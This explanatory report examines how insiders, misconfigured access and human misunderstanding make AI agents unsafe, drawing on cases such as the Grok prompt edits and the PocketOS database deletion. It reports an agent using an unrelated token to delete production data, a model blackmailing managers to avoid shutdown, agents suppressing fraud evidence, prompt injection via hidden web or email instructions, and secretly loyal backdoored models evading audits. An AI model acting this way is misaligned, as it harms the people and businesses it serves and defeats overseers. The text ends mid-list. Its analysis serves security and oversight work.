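# Insider threats, misconfiguration and human misunderstanding as sources of unsafe AI agent behaviour

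## The people who shape what an AI agent does

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a company's expense software, to carry out a task in many steps with little human input. Businesses use agents to write software, search documents, answer email and handle paperwork. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, but an agent that makes a mistake can delete a file or submit a form itself.

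An AI agent may do harm because of its model or because of the people who set it up, use it and oversee it. Models sometimes act against what their developers or users want, which researchers call misalignment. Most policy discussion centres on the model, as the AI developer Anthropic points out in *Trustworthy agents in practice*. But people decide which files an agent can open, what standing instructions it runs under, what task it gets and whether anyone checks its actions. They can make it unsafe in three ways. An insider, meaning a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, may misdirect the agent on purpose. Someone may leave it with access or settings that nobody intended. Someone may also act on a false belief about the agent, its task or its surroundings.

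### What an agent is made of

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or remember yesterday's work without a harness, the software that passes instructions to the model, runs its tool calls and returns the results. For that reason, *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) does not count a language model alone as an agent.

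The harness places a system prompt before every task. This is a set of standing instructions written by whoever builds or deploys the agent. In the harness that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes, the system prompt combines a persona, rules of behaviour, notes on each tool and the agent's memory, which is information the harness keeps between sessions. People typically write these pieces in configuration files. The agent also needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof that it may act. The environment is outside the harness and consists of the files, websites and databases the agent works on. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, distinguishes the harness from the environment because many failures arise when the two interact.

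Sandboxes and permission rules are both controls in the harness, and they are easy to confuse. A sandbox sets a technical limit on what the agent can reach. Permission rules determine which actions inside that limit run automatically, which need a person's approval and which the harness refuses. Gertler and colleagues explain that one control can fail while the other holds, so an agent can stay inside an intact sandbox and still destroy everything in it. Written instructions are weaker than either control, because a line in the system prompt that forbids deletion may influence the model's output but does not block a deletion.

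The surrounding software also greatly affects an agent's ability. On one set of 50 mobile programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in the OpenCode harness and 12% in the Cursor harness, though the comparison did not equalise computing effort.

In an example from Anthropic, an employee asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The harness sends the model the system prompt, any stored memory and the request. The model responds by requesting a tool, for example to open the first photograph. The harness checks that request against the permission rules, runs it and adds the result to the model's next input. These steps repeat as the agent reads amounts, sorts expenses and submits the claim. Then the expense system flags a hotel bill above the nightly cap, and the agent asks the employee whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. By this point,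 several people have influenced what the agent does. Somebody connected the shared drive, somebody may have written a rule requiring confirmation before a claim is submitted, and Anthropic trained the model to pause when a request is ambiguous.

### Who can change what

| Person or organisation | What they can change | How far the change reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, which trains the model | The model's trained behaviour | Every task of every agent that uses the model |
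| Evaluator, who tests a model or agent | The harness, prompt, tools and surroundings of the test | The test, and any outside system that the agent can reach from it |
| Deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work | The systems, data and credentials within the agent's reach | Every task in that organisation |
| Operator, who configures or runs a particular agent | System prompt, permission rules, stored memory | Every task under that configuration |
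| User, who gives the agent a task | The request and the material that goes with it | One task, unless the harness saves something to memory |
| Approver, who accepts or refuses proposed actions | Whether an action goes ahead | One action or plan, unless the approval becomes a standing rule |

One person can fill several of these roles. A freelancer who installs a coding agent on a laptop is its deployer, operator, user and approver at once. Companies also name the roles differently. A customer who builds on a company's models is a "developer" in OpenAI's documents and an "operator" in Anthropic's.

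Developers try to settle in advance whose instructions should prevail. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the business that built the application, then the user's. Text returned by a tool has no authority of its own. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models likewise names Anthropic, operators and users as the parties whose instructions count. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that customers and users cannot override and a larger set of defaults that they can. Training does not guarantee that models will follow these rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully match the *Model Spec*.

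Evaluators control almost everything about a test. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), the evaluator replaced an agent's default system prompt, swapped its tools for two that never touched the network, and varied only the contents of its memory. Every model saw the same ten articles. Such a test shows how an agent behaves in the evaluator's harness, and the same model may behave differently in another. OpenAI ran preliminary experiments after models in its July 2026 security evaluations reached other companies' systems. According to Gertler and colleagues, OpenAI found that a production harness and system prompt could reduce the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems more than 100-fold. OpenAI measured this on only one of its own evaluations, so the figure is weak evidence about other settings.

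Deployers know things about how an agent is set up that the model's developer cannot. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once the model is combined with particular tools and systems. They also point to another group, the outside companies that make the tools. A toolmaker can change a product after a deployer has checked it, and the agent goes on treating it as trusted.

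Operators and users often see only part of the setup. A user may not know that a system prompt exists, or that the software has dropped the early part of a long conversation because the model cannot process it all. The user is then mistaken about what information the agent has. Anthropic reports that people who are repeatedly asked for approval sometimes tune the requests out. In its coding product, it added a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start, which reduces interruptions but makes each approval cover more.

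### Intention, settings and belief

An insider threat is someone who intentionally uses their authorised access to cause harm. Many security bodies also count careless harm by staff, but the narrower definition separates malice from error. A misconfiguration is a difference between the access or settings a system has and those that the people responsible for it intended. It can go unnoticed for years and cause no harm. A misunderstanding is a person's false belief about what an agent can do, what it was told or where it is working.

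These definitions leave out some bad decisions. For example, a deployer might give an agent full control of a customer database to save time, knowing what that involves and accepting the danger. The deployer is reckless, but the settings match the intention, nobody believes anything false and nobody wants harm.

More often, the causes combine. Suppose an administrator gives an agent a database key, believing it is read-only when it also permits deletion. The belief is a misunderstanding, and the unintended access is a misconfiguration. Correcting the belief does not fix the access, because the key permits deletion until somebody replaces it. A misconfiguration can also cause a misunderstanding. If somebody labels a live database "test", anyone who trusts the label will wrongly think the agent is working on a test database. An employee who wants to destroy records needs no hacking skill if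 a misconfigured agent can already delete them.

Agents that edit their own harness, as some coding agents now do, are a harder case. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that loosens a test, gives a new tool write access and then switches off the approval step for that tool. The result is a misconfiguration because no responsible person intended it, but the agent made the changes. Somebody contributed by leaving those settings open to the agent.

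### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The term "human error" covers many different actions. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason sorts errors by intention, and safety regulators use much the same division. An action that does not go as planned is a slip or a lapse. A doctor who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip, as has an operator who means to click "allow once" but clicks "always allow". A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a nurse forgets a dose and gives it late, or an operator grants an agent write access for one afternoon's work and forgets to withdraw it.

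Reason calls an error a mistake when the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong. Some mistakes come from applying the wrong rule. For example, an administrator may take the permissions that worked well for a chatbot and give them to an agent that can run commands. Other mistakes come from missing knowledge, as when a newcomer writes "do not touch customer records" in the system prompt and believes that this blocks access to the records.

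Violations are deliberate departures from a rule, and Reason stresses in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* that they are usually not malevolent. In his example, British Rail forbade railway shunters to stand between wagons that were moving together, but some couplings were so short that a shunter could fasten them only when the buffers touched and compressed. Workers broke the rule to get the job done, and some died. An engineer running an agent overnight faces a milder version of the same problem when company policy requires approval for each of the agent's 300 file changes and nobody is awake to give it, so the engineer switches the approvals off.

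That engineer has deliberately created a misconfiguration, because the settings no longer match what the organisation meant. It is still not an insider threat, because the engineer did not intend harm. *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator, NOPSEMA, does not count sabotage as error, because the saboteur's plan succeeded in causing the intended damage. Well-meant violations often also involve a false belief that nothing bad will follow.

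The classification is useful in practice because the remedies differ. HSE, the British safety regulator, advises that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses but better design makes them rarer. It describes good training as the main protection against mistakes. It also warns that investigators often classify a poorly trained worker's mistake as a violation. This error is easy to make with agents, since the record may show only that somebody switched off a safeguard and will not show whether that person knew about the rule.

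### Outsiders and misaligned models

A stranger can influence an agent without any access to the organisation. *Towards Modeling Cybersecurity Behavior of Humans in Organizations* (Kürtz, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent researches a question on the web and opens a page with hidden instructions to disclose the user's confidential information. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and Kürtz compares it to the confidence tricks that criminals play on employees. An insider could do the same thing, for example an employee who wants to do damage and puts the instructions in a shared company document. A misconfiguration that gives the agent too much access can make the outsider's attack worse, because the attacker can exploit whatever access the agent has.

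The phrase "AI as insider threat" describes a model's own conduct rather than an employee's. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an Anthropic experiment in which a model with access to a simulated company's emails learned that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. The model resembled an insider because it had an employee's access, but no employee told it to blackmail anyone, and Gardhouse and colleagues class its behaviour as misalignment.

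Writers also speak of an agent "misunderstanding" its task. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses the label "cognitive errors" for observable flaws in an agent's behaviour, such as overlooking an important input, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind. A person's false belief is a separate cause, and one incident can involve both.

### One request, three kinds of access

In an example from OpenAI, a user says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant deletes all the files. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to "clean up old files", meaning drafts and duplicates. The agent treats every file unchanged for two years as old, including signed contracts.

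With read-only access, the agent can list the files, but its attempt to delete them fails. The manager sees contracts on the list and rewords the request. Reason calls such events free lessons. Read-only access still carries some risk, because the agent could leak private text if it can send messages.

If the agent works on a test copy of the folder, it deletes the contracts only from the copy, and somebody can restore them from the original. A more likely problem is that a manager will think the agent worked on the real folder and believe the clutter is gone.

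On a production system, a live system that staff or customers depend on, the contracts disappear, and may be gone for good if there is no backup. The model, the request and the misreading of "old" were the same each time. Reason points out more generally that switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is a small embarrassment, while an equally ordinary slip with the controls of a nuclear power plant can help to cause a catastrophe.

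The right name for the human part of the loss depends on how the agent came to have live access. If the company meant to allow only reading and an administrator pasted in the wrong key, it was a misconfiguration that began with a slip. If the operator knew that the agent could delete files but thought it was connected to the test copy, it was a misunderstanding. If the manager wanted the contracts destroyed and chose vague words as cover, it was an insider threat. If the company had deliberately given the agent power to delete live files and everyone knew, the remaining causes are a loosely worded request and the model's failure to check what "old" meant.

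## Insiders who deliberately misdirect an agent

An insider who wants to misuse an AI agent seldom has to break into anything, because the organisation has already given them a login and may also let them instruct the agent or edit its settings. Security bodies were studying insiders long before companies used agents, and their definitions of the threat vary.

### Three official definitions

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, including vendors and repair staff as well as employees. An insider threat is the threat that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. The definition covers both losing a memory stick, which CISA classes as an unintentional threat, and sabotage, which it classes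 as an intentional one.

The CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University defines insider threat in nearly the same way. The university's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) describes it as the potential for someone with past or present access to use it, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could hurt the organisation. CERT's narrower definition of a malicious insider, quoted in SANS's *Decoding Insider Threat*, is a person who "intentionally exceeded or misused" their access.

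Until May 2023, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) defined an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. It dropped that wording because its research showed that accidents also cause losses, and because most definitions in the literature are based on access rather than malice. NPSA now defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, access or knowledge. It defines an insider threat as an insider, or group of insiders, that intends to cause harm or is likely to. An engineer careless enough to be likely to cause a loss therefore counts as an insider threat, even without intending harm. NPSA uses "threat" to mean people, while CISA and CERT use it to mean a possibility.

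The broad definitions suit a security manager, who has to prevent losses whatever their cause. According to SANS, a security training organisation, most people use "insider threat" in the narrow sense, which covers only deliberate harm.

All three bodies also define insider threats by harm to the organisation. An agent can instead harm customers or strangers for the organisation's benefit, for example by hiding evidence of a fraud that the company profits from. A definition that covers only harm to the employer would not count the manager who ordered this as an insider threat.

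Official guidance does not yet adequately cover agents. CISA revised its insider threat mitigation guide in 2026 for the first time since 2020. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material on AI covers only the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees.

### Capability, opportunity and motivation

NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, a free course for employers, explains that a deliberate insider event requires capability (the ability to carry out the act), opportunity (access and a reasonable expectation of success) and motivation (a reason to act). Each can strengthen the others. For example, a highly motivated person may learn a new skill or create an opportunity.

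Suppose a clerk wants to hide a theft by altering two years of invoices. Without an agent, the clerk must understand the database, find the right records and change the matching entries in other systems. An agent that already works with those systems might do all of it from a request in plain English. *AI Integrity* (2026), which profiles the people who might tamper with a model's training, says that insiders are limited by their individual access and expertise. An agent can loosen both limits, but it may also refuse the request, which an ordinary database tool would not do.

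An insider has more opportunity when the agent can access more than the insider can. The insider's expectation of success depends partly on the chance of getting caught, which an agent can lower or raise. If a whole department shares one agent with one account, the access log may record every action under the agent's name. A sponsored post published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, calls this an attribution gap. The insider may also be able to blame the model. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that the risk from a misaligned model inside a government agency can be functionally indistinguishable from the risk posed by its human staff. However, a harness that saves conversations will keep the insider's request in their own words, a record of purpose that editing files by hand would not leave.

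NPSA found that in almost all the cases it studied, the insider was under personal, professional or financial pressure. These pressures do not depend on AI. Agents are more likely to change how much there is to gain from an insider's help. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* argues that covert influence over AI systems becomes more valuable as the systems take on more responsibilities, such as military targeting or writing production code. That could attract backers with more money than the insider has. *AI Integrity* lists recruiting insiders as one way a state could interfere with a model's training. These expectations are inferred from how agents work and have not yet been tested against counts of insider crimes.

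### Changing the standing instructions

Anyone who can edit an agent's system prompt can change how it behaves for every user at once. The best-known cases involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Twice in 2025, xAI attributed Grok's behaviour to an edit that nobody had approved.

In February 2025, shortly after the release of Grok 3, X users found an instruction in Grok's publicly visible system prompt to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin's explanation on X that an employee had pushed the change, believing it would help, without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. Babuschkin did not name the person, whom he described as a former OpenAI employee who had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture",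 and said Musk was not involved at any point. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) quotes him calling the change "obviously not in line with our values". xAI reversed it after users pointed it out. Babuschkin took the episode as a sign that the system was working because the open prompt had let the public catch the problem, though the edit had gone live before any colleague confirmed it.

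In the May case, Grok's account on X began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary and got an explanation of the claims and of an anti-apartheid song. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI did not answer reporters for more than a day.

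xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok response bot. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies and core values. The company admitted that someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had reversed the modification.

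The statement did not name anyone, quote the altered text or explain how the person got past the review. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* listed a political stunt, a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment as possible explanations, without establishing which was correct. It also noted that Musk had amplified similar rhetoric about South Africa. Grok generated a reply to a user blaming "some rogue employee", but a chatbot's reply is poor evidence of who edited its prompt. In both cases, the account of who did it and why comes from a company with a reason to blame an individual.

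Harmful output does not by itself indicate a deliberate edit. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed the Nazi references Grok posted in July 2025 on an update to code that fed into the bot.

Grok was a chatbot replying in public, so the edits to its prompt affected only what it said. The same sort of edit to an agent's prompt could result in payments, deletions or messages sent in the company's name. An organisation whose review process lets one person change a chatbot's prompt unseen can make the same mistake with an agent, but the change probably would not be discovered as quickly. Users caught the February edit by reading Grok's prompt, and they noticed the May edit because Grok answered a question about baseball by talking about South Africa. If somebody tells an accounts agent to check one supplier's invoices less strictly,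 the result is a series of ordinary-looking payments that perhaps two people ever see.

### Using an agent whose access is wider than one's own

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it has legitimate authority and is led to use it for someone who lacks it. In an old example, a compiler (a program that turns source code into software) has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission asks the compiler to save its output there, and the compiler overwrites the bills.

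With an agent, the problem can arise like this:

1. A company gives its personnel agent a credential that opens every salary record, because the finance director needs reports on pay.
2. An employee who may see only their own record asks the agent for a comparison of senior managers' salaries.
3. The harness passes the request to the model, and the model asks to open the salary records.
4. The database checks the credential. It belongs to the agent and is valid, so the database releases the records.
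5. The agent writes the comparison and sends it to the employee.

Every access check correctly determined whether the agent could read the records, but none covered whether the employee could. The agent followed the employee's instructions using access granted by the company, and nothing limited those instructions to records the employee was allowed to read. This can happen without any misunderstanding by the employee, who may know exactly what the agent can reach.

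The model might notice that the request looks improper, but it would need to know who is asking and what that person may see. Limiting the agent to the user's own permissions is more dependable. This closes that gap, but insiders can still use the agent to misuse their existing access faster, and the agent remains vulnerable to other people's instructions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* mentions an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which security researchers hid instructions in an email and got the agent to reveal a user's sensitive information without the user's knowledge. An employee would have an easier job because they could ask the agent directly. Since the researchers played outsiders, the test demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how often employees exploit it.

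### Training a model to favour someone

An insider with access to a model's training could change its behaviour more deeply than any prompt can. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as a model's orientation towards a particular actor's interests that someone has intentionally caused and that operators, users and auditors do not know about. The beneficiary could be a state, a company or an executive. Loyalties vary in how often they are active, from a single rare trigger to every conversation. They also vary in how much the model decides for itself, from producing a fixed output to working out what would best serve the beneficiary.

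Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI systems secretly loyal to the leaders of institutions are a major risk factor for AI-assisted coups. A human plotter normally depends on many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plot. Secretly loyal systems in the right posts would make those people less necessary. They were describing a future danger, and nobody had yet built such a model to study.

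In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to be secretly loyal to one politician. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to encourage users towards extreme and harmful acts that would benefit the politician, but only when a user already showed extreme views of a kind that would help that politician. Otherwise the models were to behave as normal assistants. On new test conversations, the trained behaviour appeared in about 70% of the cases meant to trigger it, at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the trigger, and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

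They then tested whether an auditor could find the loyalty by talking to the model, without seeing its training data or internal workings. Five standard techniques found nothing when the auditor did not know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the name, the best result for any of the three models was 17%, and many attempts still found nothing. An automated auditor given every detail drew out the behaviour more often, but in 70% of such audits it also got loyal-looking answers from the smallest Qwen model before that model had any of this training. An auditor who knows exactly what to look for can therefore find apparent loyalty in a model that was not trained to have it.

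Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the data for suspicious content, and it picked out planted conversations even when they made up about 3% of the total, though false alarms increased as the share fell. This method helps an honest developer, but it is little use to a customer who receives only the finished model or to a developer whose insider controls the data checks.

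The experiment demonstrates a narrow loyalty in small conversational models without tools. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats broader loyalties, in which the model decides when and how to help its beneficiary, as an open question. As a hint of what one might look like, it cites the discovery in July 2025 that Grok 4 consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of its origin. If so, the behaviour falls outside the agenda's definition, which requires that somebody caused the loyalty on purpose.

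According to *AI Integrity*, an employee may already have direct access to a model's training systems and data, while a foreign state has to hack its way in or recruit someone. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, a reply to warnings about such AIs, argues that an attacker would most likely direct an automated AI researcher to install the secret loyalty. An employee who did this would be misdirecting one agent to corrupt another model.

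The same essay is fairly optimistic about defence. It argues that secret loyalties are easier to guard against than models that turn against people of their own accord, because an insider who has to ask an AI for help leaves the request in a chat log, and an attack on one AI company does not corrupt its rivals' models. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* adds that investigators can start by testing for favouritism towards specific, identifiable beneficiaries. However, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* points out that an attacker with access to the training pipeline could compromise the monitor too, and calls for strict controls on that access for executives as well as staff. Chat logs look like a sound defence against a junior engineer, but a much weaker one against someone who can decide which logs to keep.

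### Asking an agent to help with a cover-up

Most insiders cannot edit a system prompt or alter a training run, but they can type a request, and the outcome depends on whether the model complies.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested this with agents instructed to suppress evidence of fraud and violence to protect a company's profits. In most runs, the agent did so. GLM 4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, followed the illegal instructions every time. Google's Gemini 2.5 complied in eight of ten runs and Gemini 3 Pro in nine. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok-3 discussed the evidence in every run before suppressing it. In two runs, Grok-4 suppressed the evidence of fraud but kept the evidence of violence.

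The models generally recognised that they were covering something up and did not mistake it for routine tidying. GLM 4.7 wrote explicitly about covering up evidence to protect the firm in nine runs out of ten, and GPT-4.1 mentioned human distress before going ahead. A supervisor who read this reasoning would have had clear warning.

The sample is small, at ten runs per model, and the models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The instructions were also presented as serving the company, which makes the results better evidence of how agents respond to corrupt managers than to a lone embezzler. Developers train models to give weight to the business that deploys them, so an agent may obey an order that appears to come from the firm but refuse to help a clerk steal from it.

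### Who counts as an insider threat

According to Babuschkin, the employee who made the February change to Grok broke with normal practice but thought the change would help. CISA would probably call this negligence, its term for when insiders who generally know the rules choose to ignore them, and so would still count it as an insider threat. Under the narrow definition, it is instead a well-meant violation that produced a misconfiguration.

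But the employee did intend the instruction to keep certain sources out of Grok's answers, which is what people objected to. Someone can regard an act as helpful while those affected regard it as harmful, so asking only whether the person meant well would excuse a sincere propagandist. A better question is whether the person knew that the organisation or the people affected would object, and went ahead anyway. Concealment is useful evidence of that, though people also avoid reviews because reviews are slow. Whoever changed Grok's prompt in May bypassed an existing review, which looks worse than failing to ask but does not establish a motive.

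A chief executive might order staff to make the company's purchasing agent favour a supplier that the executive secretly owns. If the staff follow the approval process, the log will show an authorised change. NPSA's old definition, which depended on "unauthorised purposes", is hard to apply here because the suspect is the person who grants authorisation. The narrow definition works better because it covers anyone who deliberately uses authorised access to cause harm, whatever their seniority. Seniority still affects which safeguards work, since review by a colleague achieves little if the colleague reports to the person under review.

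Disclosure also matters, and the executive with the hidden stake is an insider threat largely because the stake is hidden. If a company openly builds an agent that recommends its own products, customers can discount the advice or go elsewhere. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues similarly that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with a trained model's loyalty if the developer has documented it, but that a secret loyalty is designed to escape them.

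An outsider can also trick an employee into misdirecting an agent. For example, a caller posing as technical support might persuade an administrator to paste a paragraph into an agent's system prompt, causing the agent to forward customer files. CISA classes an employee who falls for a phishing email as an accidental insider threat. In the narrow sense, the administrator is not a threat, because the caller intended the harm and the administrator misunderstood who was calling and what the text would do.

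If the administrator had taken money to paste the same paragraph, CISA would call it a collusive threat, and it would also meet the narrow definition. The edit, the account and the damage would be the same in both cases, and an investigator could not tell from the agent's log which one had happened. Coercion is an intermediate case. An administrator who gives in to blackmail knows what the text will do and pastes it deliberately, so the act counts as an insider threat even though the administrator never wanted the harm and the blackmailer bears most of the blame.

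## Misconfigured access and settings

An agent can also have the means to do serious damage when nobody intends harm. A misconfiguration is a difference between actual and intended settings, so an investigator has to establish both. The actual settings are usually on a settings page, but the intended ones may exist in a written policy, only in one administrator's memory, or nowhere.

### Two hard cases for the definition

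OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs on its user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) explains that OpenClaw's gateway does not, by default, require strict authentication for connections from the same computer. Attackers exploited this with malicious links. When a user clicked one, their browser sent authentication tokens to the attacker, who could then run commands on the user's computer.

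Users did not choose that default, and many would not have known it existed. It still fits the definition of a misconfiguration if the test is what users meant the agent to allow, even if they had no opinion on that setting. People who install a personal agent do not mean to let strangers run commands on their computers. An unsafe default is therefore a misconfiguration of the user's system, even when the product works as its makers planned.

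Sometimes there is little evidence of what anyone intended. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, suggest piecing together an agent's "mandate" from the user's instructions, work tickets, company policy and approved exceptions. That evidence may support a given action, contradict it or leave its status unknown. They would send unknown cases to a person for review rather than automatically treat them as violations.

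The other hard case is broad access that somebody chose knowingly and later regretted, as the reckless deployer might after the agent wipes the customer database. This is a bad decision rather than a misconfiguration, since otherwise people could redescribe their choices as accidents. Broad access is a misconfiguration if it was meant to be temporary and somebody forgot to withdraw it, or if somebody granted it against company policy.

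Whether access was accidental or deliberate matters less to somebody whose job is to fix the system. Salomon and colleagues, who work for the security company Bluebear, propose a category that covers both, which they call an "agentic posture vulnerability". It is a lasting setup in which an agent doing its normal work can cause a serious effect that exceeds its mandate, skips a required check or leaves too little evidence to trace. The category is useful for listing what to repair, but it doesn't help much in explaining how a problem arose.

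### How the main kinds work

**Access beyond the task.** An agent usually works through an identity created for a wider purpose, such as a developer's login. The systems it contacts check the identity but have no information about the task. People granted too much access even before agents existed, because narrow access causes failed commands and extra requests, while excess access causes no visible trouble until somebody uses it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privileges than they needed.

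People also find it hard to write good limits in advance. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants either wrote a permission policy or approved an agent's actions step by step. In the initial sample of 94 people, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval. Only 16 of them wrote policies, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though the full sample gave a similar result.

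**Credentials within the agent's reach.** A coding agent on a laptop can often read any file its user can read. Many services accept a token from anyone who presents it. An old token in a forgotten file can therefore give the agent access to a service that nobody connected it to, and this access will not appear in the agent's official list of tools.

If an agent, or a server that provides its tools, accepts requests without authentication, a stranger can misuse it just by sending a request. Someone may have turned authentication off for a test, or put a service meant for one office on a public address.

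An agent can confuse test and production systems because the same command works on both, and often the only difference is an address in a configuration file. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes an agent that responded to a database warning by dropping 87 tables. The configuration file pointed at the production system, and the database tool did not check for this.

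A backup helps only if whatever destroys the original cannot also destroy the copy. Madden mentions another agent that deleted an Amazon-hosted database along with its snapshots. An administrator who sees "daily backups: on" may not realise that the same credential can delete both the database and its backups.

### Checking the kinds against Microsoft's list

Microsoft has published a list of ten misconfigurations that its security researchers see in agents built with Copilot Studio, its product for making business agents. Several involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

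| Microsoft's item | How it typically arises | Closest kind above |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shared with the whole organisation | Broad sharing is quick | Access beyond the task, for the agent's users |
| No authentication required | Off for testing, left at a default, or thought optional | No authentication |
| Web requests to risky addresses | A builder copies a sample or tests an internal address | None |
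| Ability to email data outside | A builder adds email without restricting recipients | None |
| Dormant agents and connections | People forget them | None |
| Agent runs under its builder's login | Convenience, or a tool's default | Access beyond the task |
| Keys written into the agent's logic | Somebody pastes them in while debugging | Credentials within reach |
| MCP tools that nobody reviews | Active by default, copied from another agent, or left over | Access beyond the task |
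| No instructions for the model | A builder leaves them out or unfinished | None |
| No active owner | The owner leaves the organisation | None |

Half the items have no good match. Two concern routes by which data can leave, which are dangerous even when the agent can read only what it should. Missing instructions are a fault in settings but not in access. Dormant and ownerless agents become misconfigured without anyone changing a setting, because the organisation's needs change while the agent's access stays the same.

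Microsoft's ten items include neither deletable backups nor confusion between test and production systems, probably because Copilot Studio is mainly for business assistants, while the database incidents involve coding agents. Microsoft gives no counts, so its list is evidence that those ten faults occur, but not of how often.

In Microsoft's example, a member of a support team connects a help-desk agent to internal customer tables through an MCP tool, then decides that the agent needs no authentication because only colleagues will use it. By Microsoft's count, this agent has more than half of the ten faults. Each decision seems reasonable to the person who makes it, and no security team receives an alert.

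### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Abdelwahab, describe the same main sequence of events.

On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The agent sent a single deletion command to Railway, whose system accepted the token and immediately deleted the production database and its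 volume-level backups. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

In their first-hand accounts, Crane and Abdelwahab both describe the credential as a Railway API token, which lets programs send commands to Railway. Both also reproduce the deletion command, which was sent to Railway's own address with that token attached. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Abdelwahab adds that it was an account token, the broadest type Railway offers. Two later reports differ from these accounts and from each other. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent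 found an AWS key, which is a key for Amazon's cloud. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that the agent "was allowed to operate with production-level access". PocketOS had allowed such access only in the sense that it left a powerful token where the agent could read it.

Reports also differ on how much data Railway recovered. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway restored the data on Sunday evening from separate disaster backups, but that a three-month gap remained. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. The gap matches what Crane described on Saturday, before the recovery, so The Deep Dive may have repeated an outdated detail. But Railway had an interest in reporting a full recovery.

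Several human decisions had to go wrong for the loss to happen as it did:

1. Crane created a token that covered the whole account, believing it was for domains. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page did not make the right choice obvious.
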